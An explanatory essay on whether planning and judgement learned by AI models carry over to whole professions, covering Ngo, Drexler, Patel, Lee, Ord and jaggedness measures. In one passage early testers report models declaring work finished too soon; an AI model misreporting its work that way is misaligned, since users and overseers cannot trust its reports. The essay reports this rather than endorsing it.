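# From general AI capability to competence in science, politics and other professions

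## The question and the ideas it rests on

Artificial intelligence (AI) products such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, which are programs that learn from very large amounts of text and can then write, calculate, answer questions and operate other software. People use the same model to check a contract, repair a website and summarise a medical trial, although those jobs have little in common. Researchers disagree about how far this versatility will go. Some argue that a model that learns to plan, judge and learn on some tasks will be able to do many professional jobs it was not trained for, including those of scientists, executives and policymakers. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, calls this the generalisation-based approach and contrasts it with a task-based approach, in which an AI does well at each task because its developers optimised it for that task. Others expect that each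 profession will need its own training data and practice. If skills carry over easily, AI could become capable of many kinds of expert work within a short time; otherwise it will take them on one by one, as developers train it for each.

The models of late 2026 are much stronger than the chatbots of a few years earlier. In testing before its November release, Claude Fable 5.2 designed three working electronic devices from scratch and solved two open problems in black hole physics, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). GPT-6 Astra, introduced in September in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, can operate a computer for a user, update a firm's customer records, analyse scientific data and produce finished spreadsheets and presentations.

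### Three claims that can fail separately

The prediction that general AI will soon replace experts combines three claims: that skills learned on some tasks carry over to others, that these skills add up to competence in a whole role, and that competence in a role quickly leads to displacement. Displacement means a fall in demand for human workers in a job because AI does the work.

Each claim can be false while the others are true. A model might master strategy games and gain nothing in commercial negotiation. It might apply careful reasoning to law and draft better clauses than most solicitors, but fail to keep track of a six-week case. Or it might do everything a hospital pharmacist does while the law still requires a pharmacist's signature. Doubts about the claims also compound, so someone who gives each claim an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all three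 together only about 51 percent.

AI can also displace people without transfer. A developer could train a model on accountancy, then on tax law, then on radiology, and displace people in each. An employer can cut jobs with a model that is far from able to do a whole role, by giving it half the tasks and dividing the rest among fewer people. Evidence against transfer is therefore not, on its own, evidence that anybody's job is safe.

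### The main terms

General capability is whatever makes one AI model score better than another across many unrelated tests. In OpenAI's published figures, GPT-6 Astra beats the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on very hard mathematics (97.6 against 83.0 percent on FrontierMath Tier 4), professional work (41.4 against 18.1 percent on AutomationBench), and turning known software flaws into working attacks (42.4 against 30.3 percent on ExploitGym). The term applies whether one broad ability improved or OpenAI trained the newer model harder in each field.

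Domain competence is the ability to do the work of a particular profession to the standard its practitioners accept. A model is competent in bookkeeping if a qualified bookkeeper would sign off the accounts it prepares every month, including the difficult months. A high mark in an accountancy exam is only some evidence of that competence.

Transfer is improvement on one kind of task caused by learning another. Near transfer is to similar tasks and far transfer is to dissimilar ones. A model that practises repairing Python programs shows near transfer if it gets better at repairing JavaScript programs, and far transfer if it also gets better at planning a clinical trial. Learning in one context can also undermine performance in another, which the University of Delaware's *Definitions of Transfer* calls negative transfer.

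In people, even a small change of material can prevent transfer. The National Research Council's *How People Learn* (2000) describes a student who learned, after enormous practice, to remember long strings of digits. He read them as winning times in famous races, so that 94100 became 9.41 seconds for 100 yards. When researchers gave him letters, he could again remember only about seven. Transfer can also be "far" in several ways. Barnett and Ceci's *When and where do we apply what we learn?* (2002) sets out nine dimensions along which two situations can differ, and argues that a single estimate of the size of far transfer would be misguided.

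Jaggedness means large differences in one model's ability between tasks that people find similarly hard. Ethan Mollick, in One Useful Thing's *The Shape of AI*, recalls that he and his co-authors coined the phrase "jagged frontier" in 2023 for work that AI does very well or very badly in ways that human intuition fails to predict. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose a way to measure it. For each task they take the model's score *x*, subtract the human average *μ*, and divide by the human standard deviation *σ*:

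*z* = (*x* − *μ*) / *σ*

The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of *z* across all tasks, with each *z* capped at a limit such as 3 in either direction so that one vastly superhuman score cannot dominate the result. An index of zero means the model is smooth: it is above or below people by the same amount on every task.

Their worked example uses Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. On a 2025 mathematics contest, it scored 13.2 points against a human average of 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5, which gives a *z* of 1.99. On the ARC-AGI-1 visual puzzles, it scored 41 percent against a human average of 64.2, for a *z* of −1.02. The index for the pair is 1.50. For the next model, Gemini 3 Pro, the index falls to 0.91, mostly because the puzzle score rose to 75 percent. Two tasks only illustrate the method, but the weakness on these puzzles kept shrinking. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores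 98.5 percent on the same test.

Displacement differs from assistance. A publisher displaces its translators if it closes its translation desk because a model now does the translating, but not if it keeps them all and gives them the model to use.

### Tasks, jobs and roles with authority

Drafting a confidentiality clause is a task with a clear beginning and end, and another lawyer can judge the result. A lawyer's job includes many such tasks and also the work of coordinating them. In one week she may draft the clause, learn that her client cares more about speed than secrecy, weaken what she wrote, and decide not to raise a point that would irritate the other side. Catalogues of work list the pieces of a job, and the number of pieces depends on how the work is divided. Morris and colleagues mention the American O*NET database, with 232 work activities, and the European Commission's ESCO,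 with about 14,000 skills.

A minister's job requires authority as well as skill. Officials carry out a minister's decision because the law gives the minister power to make it, and a parliament or the voters can remove the minister if the decision turns out badly. A model that could write every briefing and foresee every consequence better than anyone in the department would still not have that power unless someone gave it.

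Being able to do each task in a job doesn't guarantee being able to do the whole job. If a worker has a 1 percent chance of making an uncorrected error at each step, a job of a hundred steps, each depending on the last, will be free of errors about 37 percent of the time (0.99 to the power of 100). People do better than this because they notice mistakes and adjust. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) treats this self-monitoring, or metacognition, as a difficulty for the AI models of its time. It also argues that human intuitions about how skill at one task carries over to others are badly wrong when applied to AI. A model that argues a legal case well may be unable to keep track of appointments, though a barrister who argues well usually can.

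Unevenness also matters in practice. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) argues that a model can be very good on average and still hard to use productively if its user cannot tell in advance which requests it will get wrong. Tests tend to miss this problem. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe an "evaluation gap" in which pre-release results often seem to overstate a system's practical usefulness because tests leave out much of the complexity of real work. The complaint has persisted through several generations of models. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold*, reports that early testers of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which OpenAI launched in November 2026, saw unproductive loops and work that the models declared finished too soon, despite impressive test scores. OpenAI believed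 that some of those reviewers had missed last-minute improvements, so the episode is weak evidence about the finished models, but it illustrates how a model can score well on tests and still work poorly in practice.

### How a language model acquires skills

Developers start with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the text in a very large collection. When it predicts badly, an algorithm slightly adjusts its weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside it. Bengio and colleagues say this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting model has learned from the writing of nearly every profession but has not practised any of them.

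Developers then train the model further by showing it good examples, rewarding answers that people prefer, and using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which is training by trial and error on tasks whose results a computer can check, such as mathematics and code. The model practices in RL environments, which are simulated workplaces or problems where it acts and receives a score. Barber and Denain, who gathered answers from 18 people in the field for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, give the example of an imitation of Excel. The model has to build a table of revenue by region from raw data, and a grading program compares the table with a reference solution. In another environment, which imitates the Bloomberg terminal, a financial data service, the model has to find the growth rates of a list of companies.

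In this kind of training, the model attempts one task many times, the grader scores every attempt, and the algorithm shifts the weights towards whatever the successful attempts did. If every attempt fails, or every attempt succeeds, there is nothing to learn from. Several of the people Barber and Denain interviewed therefore wanted tasks that a model already solves 2 or 3 percent of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 tries. This means the training cannot start from nothing in a new profession. The model must first gain some ability from pretraining or from practice on a related task. So transfer affects the cost even for a developer who plans to train for every profession separately, at a typical price of $200 to $2,000 for each task.

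Makers of environments started with mathematics and code and have since moved into office work such as expense reports and customer databases. A skill practised in simulation may work less well in the real world, a loss of performance that engineers call the sim-to-real gap. One researcher complained to Barber and Denain about the many useless environments built on hasty, faulty copies of websites.

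In-context learning happens later, during use, and leaves the weights unchanged. If a lawyer pastes in her firm's style guide, the model follows it for the rest of the session, but the next session starts without it unless the software has kept notes. Researchers use the term "continual learning" only for a model's lasting improvement from experience after release. Still, models have become good at learning within a session. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out unfamiliar environments for itself, and GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent. OpenAI quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation as saying that it also needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of the levels. This suggests high sample efficiency, meaning that the model needs little experience to reach a given level of skill, although a puzzle environment is far simpler than a law firm.

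### Why outsiders rarely know what a model has practised

When a model reviews contracts well, the result is evidence of transfer if its developer did not train it for that task. If the developer did, the result shows what money and practice can achieve in law. Observers can seldom tell which is the case, because pretraining text already contains contracts and commentary on them, and because the market in RL environments is, as Barber and Denain put it, largely behind closed doors.

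Official disclosure helps only a little. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), written for the European Union's AI Act, puts the training text at more than 10 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) and lists patent, legal, academic and government sites among the sources. It also lists private datasets from unnamed third parties, conversations from products such as ChatGPT where users' settings allow it, and material that "experienced professionals" created to represent real office work. OpenAI does not list these professionals' occupations, so readers cannot tell whether tax advisers took part.

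Developers attribute their models' professional skills sometimes to targeted training and sometimes to general capability. OpenAI attributes part of GPT-6 Astra's skill at office work to "targeted training for professional environments". Riley (2026) reports in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6.2 Astra for professional work* that that model's successor was trained in the document conventions of law, sales, finance and accounting. Anthropic, by contrast, wrote that any cybersecurity skill in Claude Sonnet 5 "likely emerges from its general capabilities, rather than targeted training". That would be a case of transfer, but outsiders have no training record to check it against. It might also be quite near transfer, since a model with long practice in programming has already practised much of what hacking requires.

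*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) recommends that testers rephrase their questions or write new ones. This can expose a model that has memorised the answers, but not one that has been trained on ten thousand similar cases. A researcher needs control over the training data to rule that out.

### A definition that requires breadth

Hendrycks and colleagues wanted a precise meaning for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term people had used loosely for years. They define it as an AI with at least "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", where versatility is breadth of skill and proficiency is depth. To measure this, they draw on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists derived from a century of statistical work on mental tests. Ten abilities, including general knowledge, mathematics,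 on-the-spot reasoning and the storage of long-term memories, each count for 10 percent of the total score. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 percent and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57 percent, and both scored zero for memory storage. Those models are now old, and the definition is more useful than the scores.

The AGI definition requires breadth but doesn't explain how breadth arises. Suppose two systems get full marks. One learned from a modest range of tasks and gained its remaining abilities through transfer, while developers trained the other using separate data and practice for each ability and every narrower skill beneath it. Both count as AGI, yet they may perform very differently in a profession that neither has practised. The score rewards some learning, since a system must store new memories and infer unstated rules from feedback, but remembering last week's procedure is far from meeting a profession's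 standard. Hendrycks and colleagues also warn against "capability contortions", in which a strength compensates for a weakness, as when a model keeps a huge document in working memory because it cannot store anything permanently. That warning distinguishes real abilities from workarounds, but doesn't address whether a system gained its abilities through transfer or developers trained them one at a time.

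The definition also leaves out specialised professional know-how, so a system could qualify as AGI while knowing no more tax law than a well-educated adult who has never practised it. Hendrycks and colleagues do not offer their score as a direct predictor of automation. They use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for an AI that does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people.

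## The case that planning and judgement carry over, and the case against

Ngo drew his distinction between the two approaches in 2020, when reinforcement learning mostly produced systems that were expert at a single game. In *AGI safety from first principles*, he compares the task-based approach to the way people harnessed electricity, a general technology for which engineers still have to design each use. He expects this approach to go a long way, but doubts that it will be the first to fill the most influential roles.

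### Why some roles may need transfer

Ngo's argument has five steps:

1. Some roles, such as chief executive, paradigm-shaping scientist and policymaker, depend on an enormous range of context. Whether a chief executive should enter a new market depends on her company's size and culture, its competitors, the governments it deals with, and how all of these will change.
2. Developers cannot easily train an AI for such a role directly. Nobody can simulate that much of the world, and there are very few chief executives to learn from by the standards of reinforcement learning, which can need billions of steps for a much simpler task.
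3. People fill these roles anyway. They reuse skills that they gained from evolution and childhood, such as fast learning, language and an understanding of other people.
4. An AI could acquire planning and learning skills in a similar way, by training on tasks with plenty of data, and then adapt quickly to a role it has never practised.
5. Developers will probably build such an AI before anyone manages to train one for these roles directly.

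Ngo concedes that the task-based approach may automate most of the tasks in medicine, law and mathematics, if developers can gather the right data. A year earlier, in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), he had suggested that a model could learn from court documents to imitate lawyers well enough to replace them in most cases, without understanding the law as they do. He was also sympathetic to the view that AI would be able to replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before any single system could do nearly all cognitive work.

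Ngo's argument therefore depends on far transfer only for roles where examples are scarce and the context is very broad. Ngo also treats the two approaches as ends of a spectrum, because dividing work into tasks is partly arbitrary. For example, advising a mining company and advising a bank could count as one task or two.

### Drexler's economy of services

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, proposed a different route, "comprehensive AI services", in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). In Ngo's summary, each service performs a bounded task with bounded resources, and services can be combined to do larger tasks. No single system has to do everything, because one of the services develops new services. A hospital that needs something no existing system can do would have a development service produce a specialist system rather than look for a general-purpose one.

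Drexler separates the capacity to learn from competence at a task. The two go together in people, since a surgeon has to learn surgery before she can perform it. With software, a developer can do the learning centrally and then release a system that performs the task without learning anything further. The developer can also pool experience, as in Drexler's example of self-driving vehicles, where every car can benefit from any one car's experience. Pooling weakens Ngo's claim that examples are scarce, because a service that advised ten thousand companies could learn from all of them. But each outcome would still take years to arrive and would have many causes.

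After several discussions with Drexler, Ngo had two main objections to the model's account of competence. The first is that many complex tasks do not divide cleanly. To write about Drexler's ideas, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of them in mind, revise it as he went, and draw on wide background knowledge. He could not see how one service would understand the ideas and pass that understanding to another service that wrote the essay. The second is that people use most of the same mental faculties for most tasks. If hiring, budgeting and negotiation all require an understanding of what other people want, it is wasteful to develop that understanding three times. A single system that had it, and that picked up new tasks quickly, would no longer be a service as Drexler uses the term.

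*Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, written more than four years after the report, points out that with language models, developers no longer need to train a model from scratch for each task. They can train one large model on a broad range of material and adapt it cheaply. In the essay's hypothetical example, automating any one task costs $1 trillion. Automating a hundred tasks would then cost $100 trillion, and companies would work through them slowly, starting with the most profitable. But if $999 billion of the cost were a one-time expense for general ability, and adapting it to each task cost $1 billion, a hundred tasks would cost $1.099 trillion, and automation would spread to almost all tasks soon after the first.

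The result depends on how the cost divides between general ability and adaptation. If each accounts for half of the first trillion dollars, a hundred tasks cost $50.5 trillion, and automation is slow again. Pretraining lets developers share some of the cost across professions, but researchers still disagree about whether developers can also share the cost of teaching judgement and persistence.

### The laboratories' bet

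In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers for a podcast, says the leading laboratories are betting that millions of checkable tasks, in thousands of varied RL environments, will produce a general problem solver. On this view, a model that has repaired software, reconciled accounts and booked travel, and has recovered from many failures, should have learned to keep making progress for weeks on an unclear problem. The bet is a practical version of Ngo's proposal to teach planning on data-rich tasks.

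People who favour the bet accept that the training is wasteful. Patel puts the models' sample efficiency during training at about a millionth of a person's. But a developer pays for training once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions. Supporters therefore judge the finished model by how well it learns within a session.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, defended the approach in a February 2026 interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He compared it with the early history of pretraining. OpenAI trained GPT-1 on a narrow collection of mostly literary text, and it did not generalise well to other kinds of text. GPT-2, trained on a broad sample of the web, generalised better. Given a list of house sizes and prices, it would continue the pattern, performing a crude linear regression that it had never seen in that form. Amodei expects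 generalisation to improve in the same way as reinforcement learning spreads from mathematics contests to code and then to many other tasks. He said that Anthropic builds environments to get generalisation and does not try to cover every skill.

Amodei also said that skills already carry over substantially from tasks a computer can check to ones it cannot. He gave no measurements, and his company profits if he is right. He still had a little doubt about work such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like the gene-editing method CRISPR, or writing a novel. In the unfavourable case he described, models master every task a computer can check and improve at much of the rest, but never fully master it.

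One weakness in the comparison with GPT-2 is that broad training data is harder to get for RL than it was for pretraining. People had already written the text for pretraining and put it online. Developers have to build RL environments or pay someone else to, and even thousands of environments may be a narrow sample of the world's work.

### Work that nobody can run again

Patel doubts that the bet will succeed on its own. He starts from a puzzle about models that operate a computer by clicking and typing. In mid-2026 they were still improving at this more slowly than at programming, although the result is just as easy to check, since either the parcel is on its way or it isn't. (The progress was slow only by comparison. In February Amodei recalled that scores on OSWorld, a test of computer use, had risen from about 15 percent to between 65 and 70 percent in a year and a quarter.)

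Patel's explanation is that a domain must be "grindable" as well as checkable. To train a model in programming, a developer can have a thousand copies of it each try to add a missing feature to an identical copy of a program. Because every attempt starts from the same state, the training algorithm can work out which choices made the difference. The developer can then reset everything and repeat the exercise. Amazon would detect and block a thousand copies of a model practising on its real checkout page, so developers have to build imitations of such sites, which takes a lot of labour.

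Patel expected models to program well enough to build these imitations themselves. He thought computer use might soon be solved, and GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI introduced three months later, can operate a computer for a user. But an electorate is much harder to copy than a shopping site. Patel asked what RL environment could make an AI as good at politics as Lyndon Johnson, who won a US Senate seat in Texas in 1948 and later became president.

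Johnson won the Democratic run-off, which in effect decided the seat, by 87 votes out of nearly a million, amid accusations that his side had added votes in one precinct. Suppose a model had advised him to spend July in small towns instead of Houston. Its only feedback would have been a win or a loss, weeks later, and that result would also have reflected thousands of other decisions and perhaps some fraud. Nobody could have rerun the campaign with July spent in Houston to see whether the result changed.

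Data from other elections would help only slowly. Suppose a piece of advice raises a candidate's chance of winning from 50 to 55 percent, which would make it very valuable. To detect this effect reliably (with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of noticing a real effect), a researcher would need about 1,600 campaigns that followed the advice and 1,600 that did not. The United States normally fills 33 or 34 Senate seats every two years, so the comparison would take nearly two centuries, and campaigning would change greatly in that time. With a faithful simulation, a developer could run all 3,200 campaigns in parallel.

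Supporters of the bet can accept all of this. Ngo's argument starts from the assumption that direct training for such roles is impractical, and Johnson himself learned politics without practising on large numbers of Senate races. In the optimistic scenario that Patel describes, a model with enough training elsewhere could arrive in Texas in 1948 and give better advice than Johnson's own. It would presumably read the county returns, talk to local organisers, notice which promises won people over and revise its plan. Because it would learn all of this in context, no one would need to build a simulation of Texas to train it.

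Patel calls it an open empirical question whether planning and judgement carry over, and offers one piece of evidence that they don't. Amodei had told him that a model trained on short contexts may do worse on long ones. (A model's context is the material it can take into account at once.) If skills don't extend from short tasks to long ones, Patel asks, why would they extend from office tasks to building a company? He admits that he may be reading too much into the remark, and he probably is. Amodei was describing how much text a model handles well, and he regards this as an engineering problem. A model that loses track of a very long document might still plan well if it has good notes.

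### Simulated clients and real ones

Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI, thinks a similar difficulty affects nearly all office work. In *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities* (2026), he compares it to the sim-to-real gap. The robotics company Figure taught a robot to walk in simulation, collecting years' worth of practice in a few hours, and the real robot then walked without any adjustment. Walking is much easier to teach this way than hammering a nail because, as a robotics executive told Lee's colleague, "the floor doesn't do anything." To teach hammering, a simulation has to reproduce the forces and friction between the hand and the hammer, and if it is slightly wrong, the robot may learn a technique that fails with a real hammer.

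Lee puts programming and mathematics in the same category as walking. A Python program follows the same rules in training as at work. Similarly, a proof written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs, is likely to satisfy mathematicians if it passes in training. But almost every office profession involves other people, who react to what the professional does. If the simulated clients in a negotiation exercise always accept a fair offer, a model will learn to make fair offers, but not what to do when a real client takes offence, stalls or goes to a competitor.

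Lee uses this to explain why AI has transformed programming and mathematics while lawyers, architects and salespeople merely use it. The explanation is plausible, but other causes would produce the same pattern. Developers concentrated on mathematics and code first, and they had huge amounts of existing code to train on. Professions also combine tasks that differ in how easily they can be simulated. A lawyer's research and drafting are easier to simulate than her negotiations, so AI may become very good at only part of her job.

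Lee's robots also practised in simulation the same task they would later perform. His examples therefore concern whether a skill carries over from simulation to the real world, and provide no evidence on whether planning skills learned in software projects would help in a negotiation.

A model might also build its own simulations. Patel calls this "dreaming" and gives the example of EfficientZero, a game-playing program. He writes that the program would probably beat a human novice if each had two hours with an unfamiliar Atari game, because it plays dozens of imagined games for every step in the real one. A model working for a law firm might similarly build practice cases from the few it has seen, practise on them overnight and update its weights.

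Patel describes this idea as speculative, and Lee's gap shows why. A board game has simple rules but is hard to play well, so a program that knows the rules can improve a great deal through rehearsal. With a judge or a client, the "rules" are how that person will react, which is most of what the model needs to learn. If it predicts the judge's reactions wrongly, it will get better at making arguments that fit those predictions but may not persuade the real judge.

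### How much a long attempt can teach

Even in a good environment, a model may learn very little from each long attempt. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, estimates how little in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. He measures information in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

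In pretraining, a model predicts the next token and then sees which one came next. GPT-3 chose from about 50,000 possible tokens and GPT-4 from about 100,000. Identifying one item in a list of that length takes about 16 bits (2¹⁶ is 65,536), so a model can learn at most about 16 bits from each token. A model that knows how common each token is can learn only about 11, and one that has already read trillions of tokens predicts so well that it can learn only about 3. Ord checks this last figure against GPT-4. He estimates that its weights take up about 3 × 10¹³ bits of storage and that its training text was about 10¹³ tokens long, which also comes to 3 bits per token.

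In reinforcement learning on a pass-or-fail task, the model produces its whole attempt before receiving a result, which contains at most one bit of information. Ord assumes at least 10,000 tokens per attempt for the longer reasoning problems of early 2025, and considers a million a reasonable guess for software and research tasks that take a person an hour or two. *What comes next with reinforcement learning* (2025), by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, gives 1 million to 100 million tokens per answer for the next generation of problems. The table applies Ord's method to each length.

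| Training signal | Tokens produced per signal | Maximum bits per token | Compared with late pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction, late in pretraining | 1 | about 3 | – |
| Long reasoning problem | 10,000 | 0.0001 | 30,000 times less |
| Long software or research task | 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 3 million times less |
| Upper end of Lambert's range | 100,000,000 | 0.00000001 | 300 million times less |

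An attempt yields a full bit only when the model has an even chance of success. If the chance is *p*, the expected information is

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

Some people in the industry consider a 2 percent success rate useful for training. At that rate, a model gains about 0.14 bits of information per attempt on average.

Ord hypothesises from this that reinforcement learning can take a model very far in the areas its developers choose, but will improve other areas much less than pretraining did. Pretraining covered thousands of subjects that nobody had in mind, from fashion advice to Ming dynasty politics, and the models surprised even the people who released them. Game-playing systems trained by reinforcement learning were much narrower. Training a DeepMind system on one Atari game usually made it worse at learning another, and DeepMind's superhuman Go player could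 not play noughts and crosses.

Ord cautions that his arithmetic gives only an upper limit on what a model can learn, and a model may fall well short of it in pretraining too. Developers can also award partial marks, which carry more information than a pass or a fail. Some bits are more useful than others, since it nearly always helps to know whether a plan worked but rarely helps to know the exact wording of a hasty online comment.

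A few bits can also achieve a lot when a model already has good options to choose from, since twenty bits are enough to pick one option out of about a million. If pretraining has given a model many ways of approaching a problem, rewards may only have to strengthen the habit of checking work before finishing, which is as useful in accountancy as in programming. But rewards would be a very slow way to teach the model which forms a Belgian court requires. Ord's calculation is therefore a stronger objection to teaching a profession's facts and customs by reward than to teaching planning that way. His Atari and Go examples are also limited evidence about language models, because those systems had no broad pretraining.

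Researchers are also working on methods that extract more from each attempt, and Patel describes one called on-policy self-distillation. A model works through a long session, gathering corrections, failed attempts and useful facts in its context, and then acts as a teacher. The base model tries the same kind of problem without that context, and the algorithm adjusts its weights so that its predictions move towards the teacher's at every token. If the model learned only a thousandth of a bit from each token in a million-token attempt, it would learn 1,000 bits from the attempt instead of one. The method needs no outside grader, so it could also apply to tasks that no computer can check. But the teacher can pass on only what it learned during the session, and it may pass on mistakes too.

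### Skills specific to one laboratory

Much of what professionals know applies only to the place where they work. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) recalls a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist had recently examined slides to decide whether a dot was a macrophage (a type of immune cell) or only looked like one. The AI researcher replied that image classification was a textbook problem and that "we could easily train for that."

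Patel thinks this answer misses why employers value people. The biologist can learn to recognise macrophages on her laboratory's slides without anyone building a training program for her. A developer could build one for an AI model, but the next laboratory may prepare its slides differently, and the biologist will have another small task tomorrow. Labelled images are fairly cheap, but many other small tasks would need purpose-built exercises. Barber and Denain's interviewees gave prices of $200 to $2,000 per exercise, so a hundred exercises for one such task would cost between $20,000 and $200,000. Patel estimates that a worker does a hundred things a day that require judgement and knowledge of the context.

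He also argues that people who think human-like AI is close face a dilemma. If models will soon learn on the job, developers have no reason to train them in advance to use Excel or a web browser, and if they won't, human-like AI is not close. He quotes Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, who compares laboratories' practice of paying doctors and other experts large sums for worked examples to the expert systems of earlier decades, in which programmers wrote experts' reasoning as rules.

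Patel considers two replies. The first is that the laboratories only need to create an automated AI researcher, which will then solve the problem of learning. He finds it implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that people have failed to solve for most of a century, and he notes that an AI researcher does not need a consultant's skill with PowerPoint. The second is that teaching a skill once, during training, is more efficient than having every copy of a model learn it at every company. Patel accepts this for common tools but thinks that people underestimate how much of a job is specific to one company.

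*On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, a commentary on the interview, gives a simpler explanation for the spending, which is that reinforcement learning clearly works and learning on the fly does not. It also asks what would happen to the lessons when the model resets every two months. This answers part of Patel's dilemma. Learning on the job comes in degrees, and even a trainee accountant who learns quickly benefits from having used Excel before. The spending suggests that the laboratories do not expect complete transfer, but it reveals little about how much they expect.

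The macrophage problem may not require training. The biologist could show a model twenty labelled slides, explain which artefacts to ignore and correct its first mistakes. Amodei expects this kind of in-context learning to achieve a lot, since a million tokens would take a person days or weeks to read. Patel suggested that programming is unusual because so much of what a programmer needs to know is already in the code. Amodei replied that a model can then learn from its context what might take a new employee six months. But the biologist may never have written down how she recognises a macrophage.

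Longer contexts also require a lot of memory. Llama 3 70B, an older Meta model that Patel uses as a reference, stores about 320 kilobytes per token of context, so a million tokens take up 320 gigabytes. If a million tokens covered a week of work, six months would need more than 8 terabytes for a single artificial employee. Engineers have found ways to compress this data, and Patel doubts that memory design is the main obstacle. His deeper objection is that people improve at their jobs by turning experience into intuition, and a perfect transcript of the past six months is a poor substitute for that.

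Continual learning would store those intuitions in the weights. Cursor, a programming tool, already updates one of its models from use, but that model learns only which suggested edits programmers accept, and it learns this from more than 400 million requests a day. A single laboratory would provide a tiny fraction of that data. Patel imagines a model that works alongside someone for a week and then receives a thumbs up or thumbs down. If the model gets a thumbs up, its base model absorbs what it learned that week, through self-distillation, dreaming or some method not yet invented.

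If this works, it would reduce the need for far transfer. Patel expects such a model to improve first at work close to what it practised in training, then at work close to that. It might go from bookkeeping to budgeting, then to advising on an acquisition. At every stage, somebody would have to be willing to use it before it was fully competent. Feedback would also have to be informative after a week, which is reasonable to expect for a budget but not for a pension reform.

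### The comparison with people

People can use skills from one set of tasks to do very different work. Some people run central banks well, although humans did not evolve to do so. In Patel's example from robotics, a person with very little practice can do useful work by operating a robot remotely, although nothing in human evolution involved moving mechanical arms at a distance. The existing hardware is evidently good enough, but robots lack a learner as capable as a person.

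This shows that broad transfer is possible. It doesn't show that training on checkable office tasks will produce it, because evolution and childhood differ from anything AI developers do. Amodei places pretraining and reinforcement learning somewhere between evolution and the learning of a lifetime, and in-context learning between people's long-term and short-term learning. A human brain starts with a great deal of useful structure, while a language model starts from random weights, so it is unfair to hold it against models that they read trillions of words when a child hears far fewer. But if no stage of AI training matches a stage of human learning, human success is a less reliable guide to what the training will produce.

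Politics may also be closer to what people evolved to do than Ngo's argument suggests. Johnson was famous for working out what other people wanted and feared, and using that knowledge to build alliances. Small groups of people did much the same thing long before there were senates. His success may therefore be fairly near transfer, and repairing software is further from Texas politics than village life was. A language model does have the advantage of having been trained on a vast record of people persuading, deceiving and governing one another. Ngo considers whether general intelligence depended on some feature of ancestral life, such as social competition, and replies that developers could probably recreate most such features in training.

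The idea that people reach these roles with little practice also needs qualification. Johnson needed far fewer attempts than a reinforcement learning algorithm would, but by 1948 he had served eleven years in the House of Representatives and lost an earlier race for the Senate. Voters and company boards also choose from many candidates, most of whom never reach the top. The people in these roles therefore show what unusually able or lucky people can do after long careers, and an AI that matched the average politician would not match Johnson. Patel makes the related point that much of the value at work comes from the very best people.

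### What would count as evidence

A high score in one profession cannot settle the dispute, because Ngo and Drexler both expect AI to do much professional work well. Better evidence is how the model became competent and how much further development it needs for the next profession.

| Observation | Expected if planning and judgement carry over | Expected if each profession needs its own training |
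|---|---|---|
| A developer adds many RL environments but excludes one profession | The model improves in the excluded profession almost as much as in the others | The model improves there only where the work resembles what it practised |
| A developer extends a model to its twentieth profession | The extra training costs much less than for the first few | The extra training costs about as much as before |
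| A model works at one company for three months | It learns local methods from ordinary corrections, as a new employee would | It repeats its early mistakes until a developer trains it on them |
| Work with unpredictable clients | Models improve at it soon after they improve at code | Models improve at it only after developers build good simulations or collect real cases |
| Users try a new model on unusual work | They often find skills that the developer did not aim for | They find few such skills |

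The results could easily be mixed. A model might bring persistence and careful checking to every profession and still need separate training in each one's facts and customs. That would support the laboratories' bet as far as planning goes, but Patel's point about macrophages would still hold.

Excluding a profession from training is the most direct test, but outsiders cannot run it on a leading model, and even a developer would find it difficult. To exclude insurance, a developer would have to remove both insurance exercises and accountancy exercises that involve claims, and the pretraining text would still contain insurance manuals. Researchers can run cleaner versions with smaller models and narrower fields. A company that uses AI can run the three-month test itself by recording which corrections it has to repeat.

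Good evidence of a model's competence will take longest to collect for roles such as head of government or founder of a scientific field. If a minister followed a model's advice and the economy grew, that would be a single case with many possible causes. The shortage of repeatable trials that prevents direct training for these roles would also make the model's competence hard to judge.

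## What studies of people show

The argument that an AI could reuse its skills in new professions relies on the example of people, whom psychologists have studied for more than a century. People who are good at one kind of mental work tend to be good at others, which gives them a modest advantage in many jobs. But practising one kind of work rarely makes a person better at a dissimilar kind.

### Spearman's general factor

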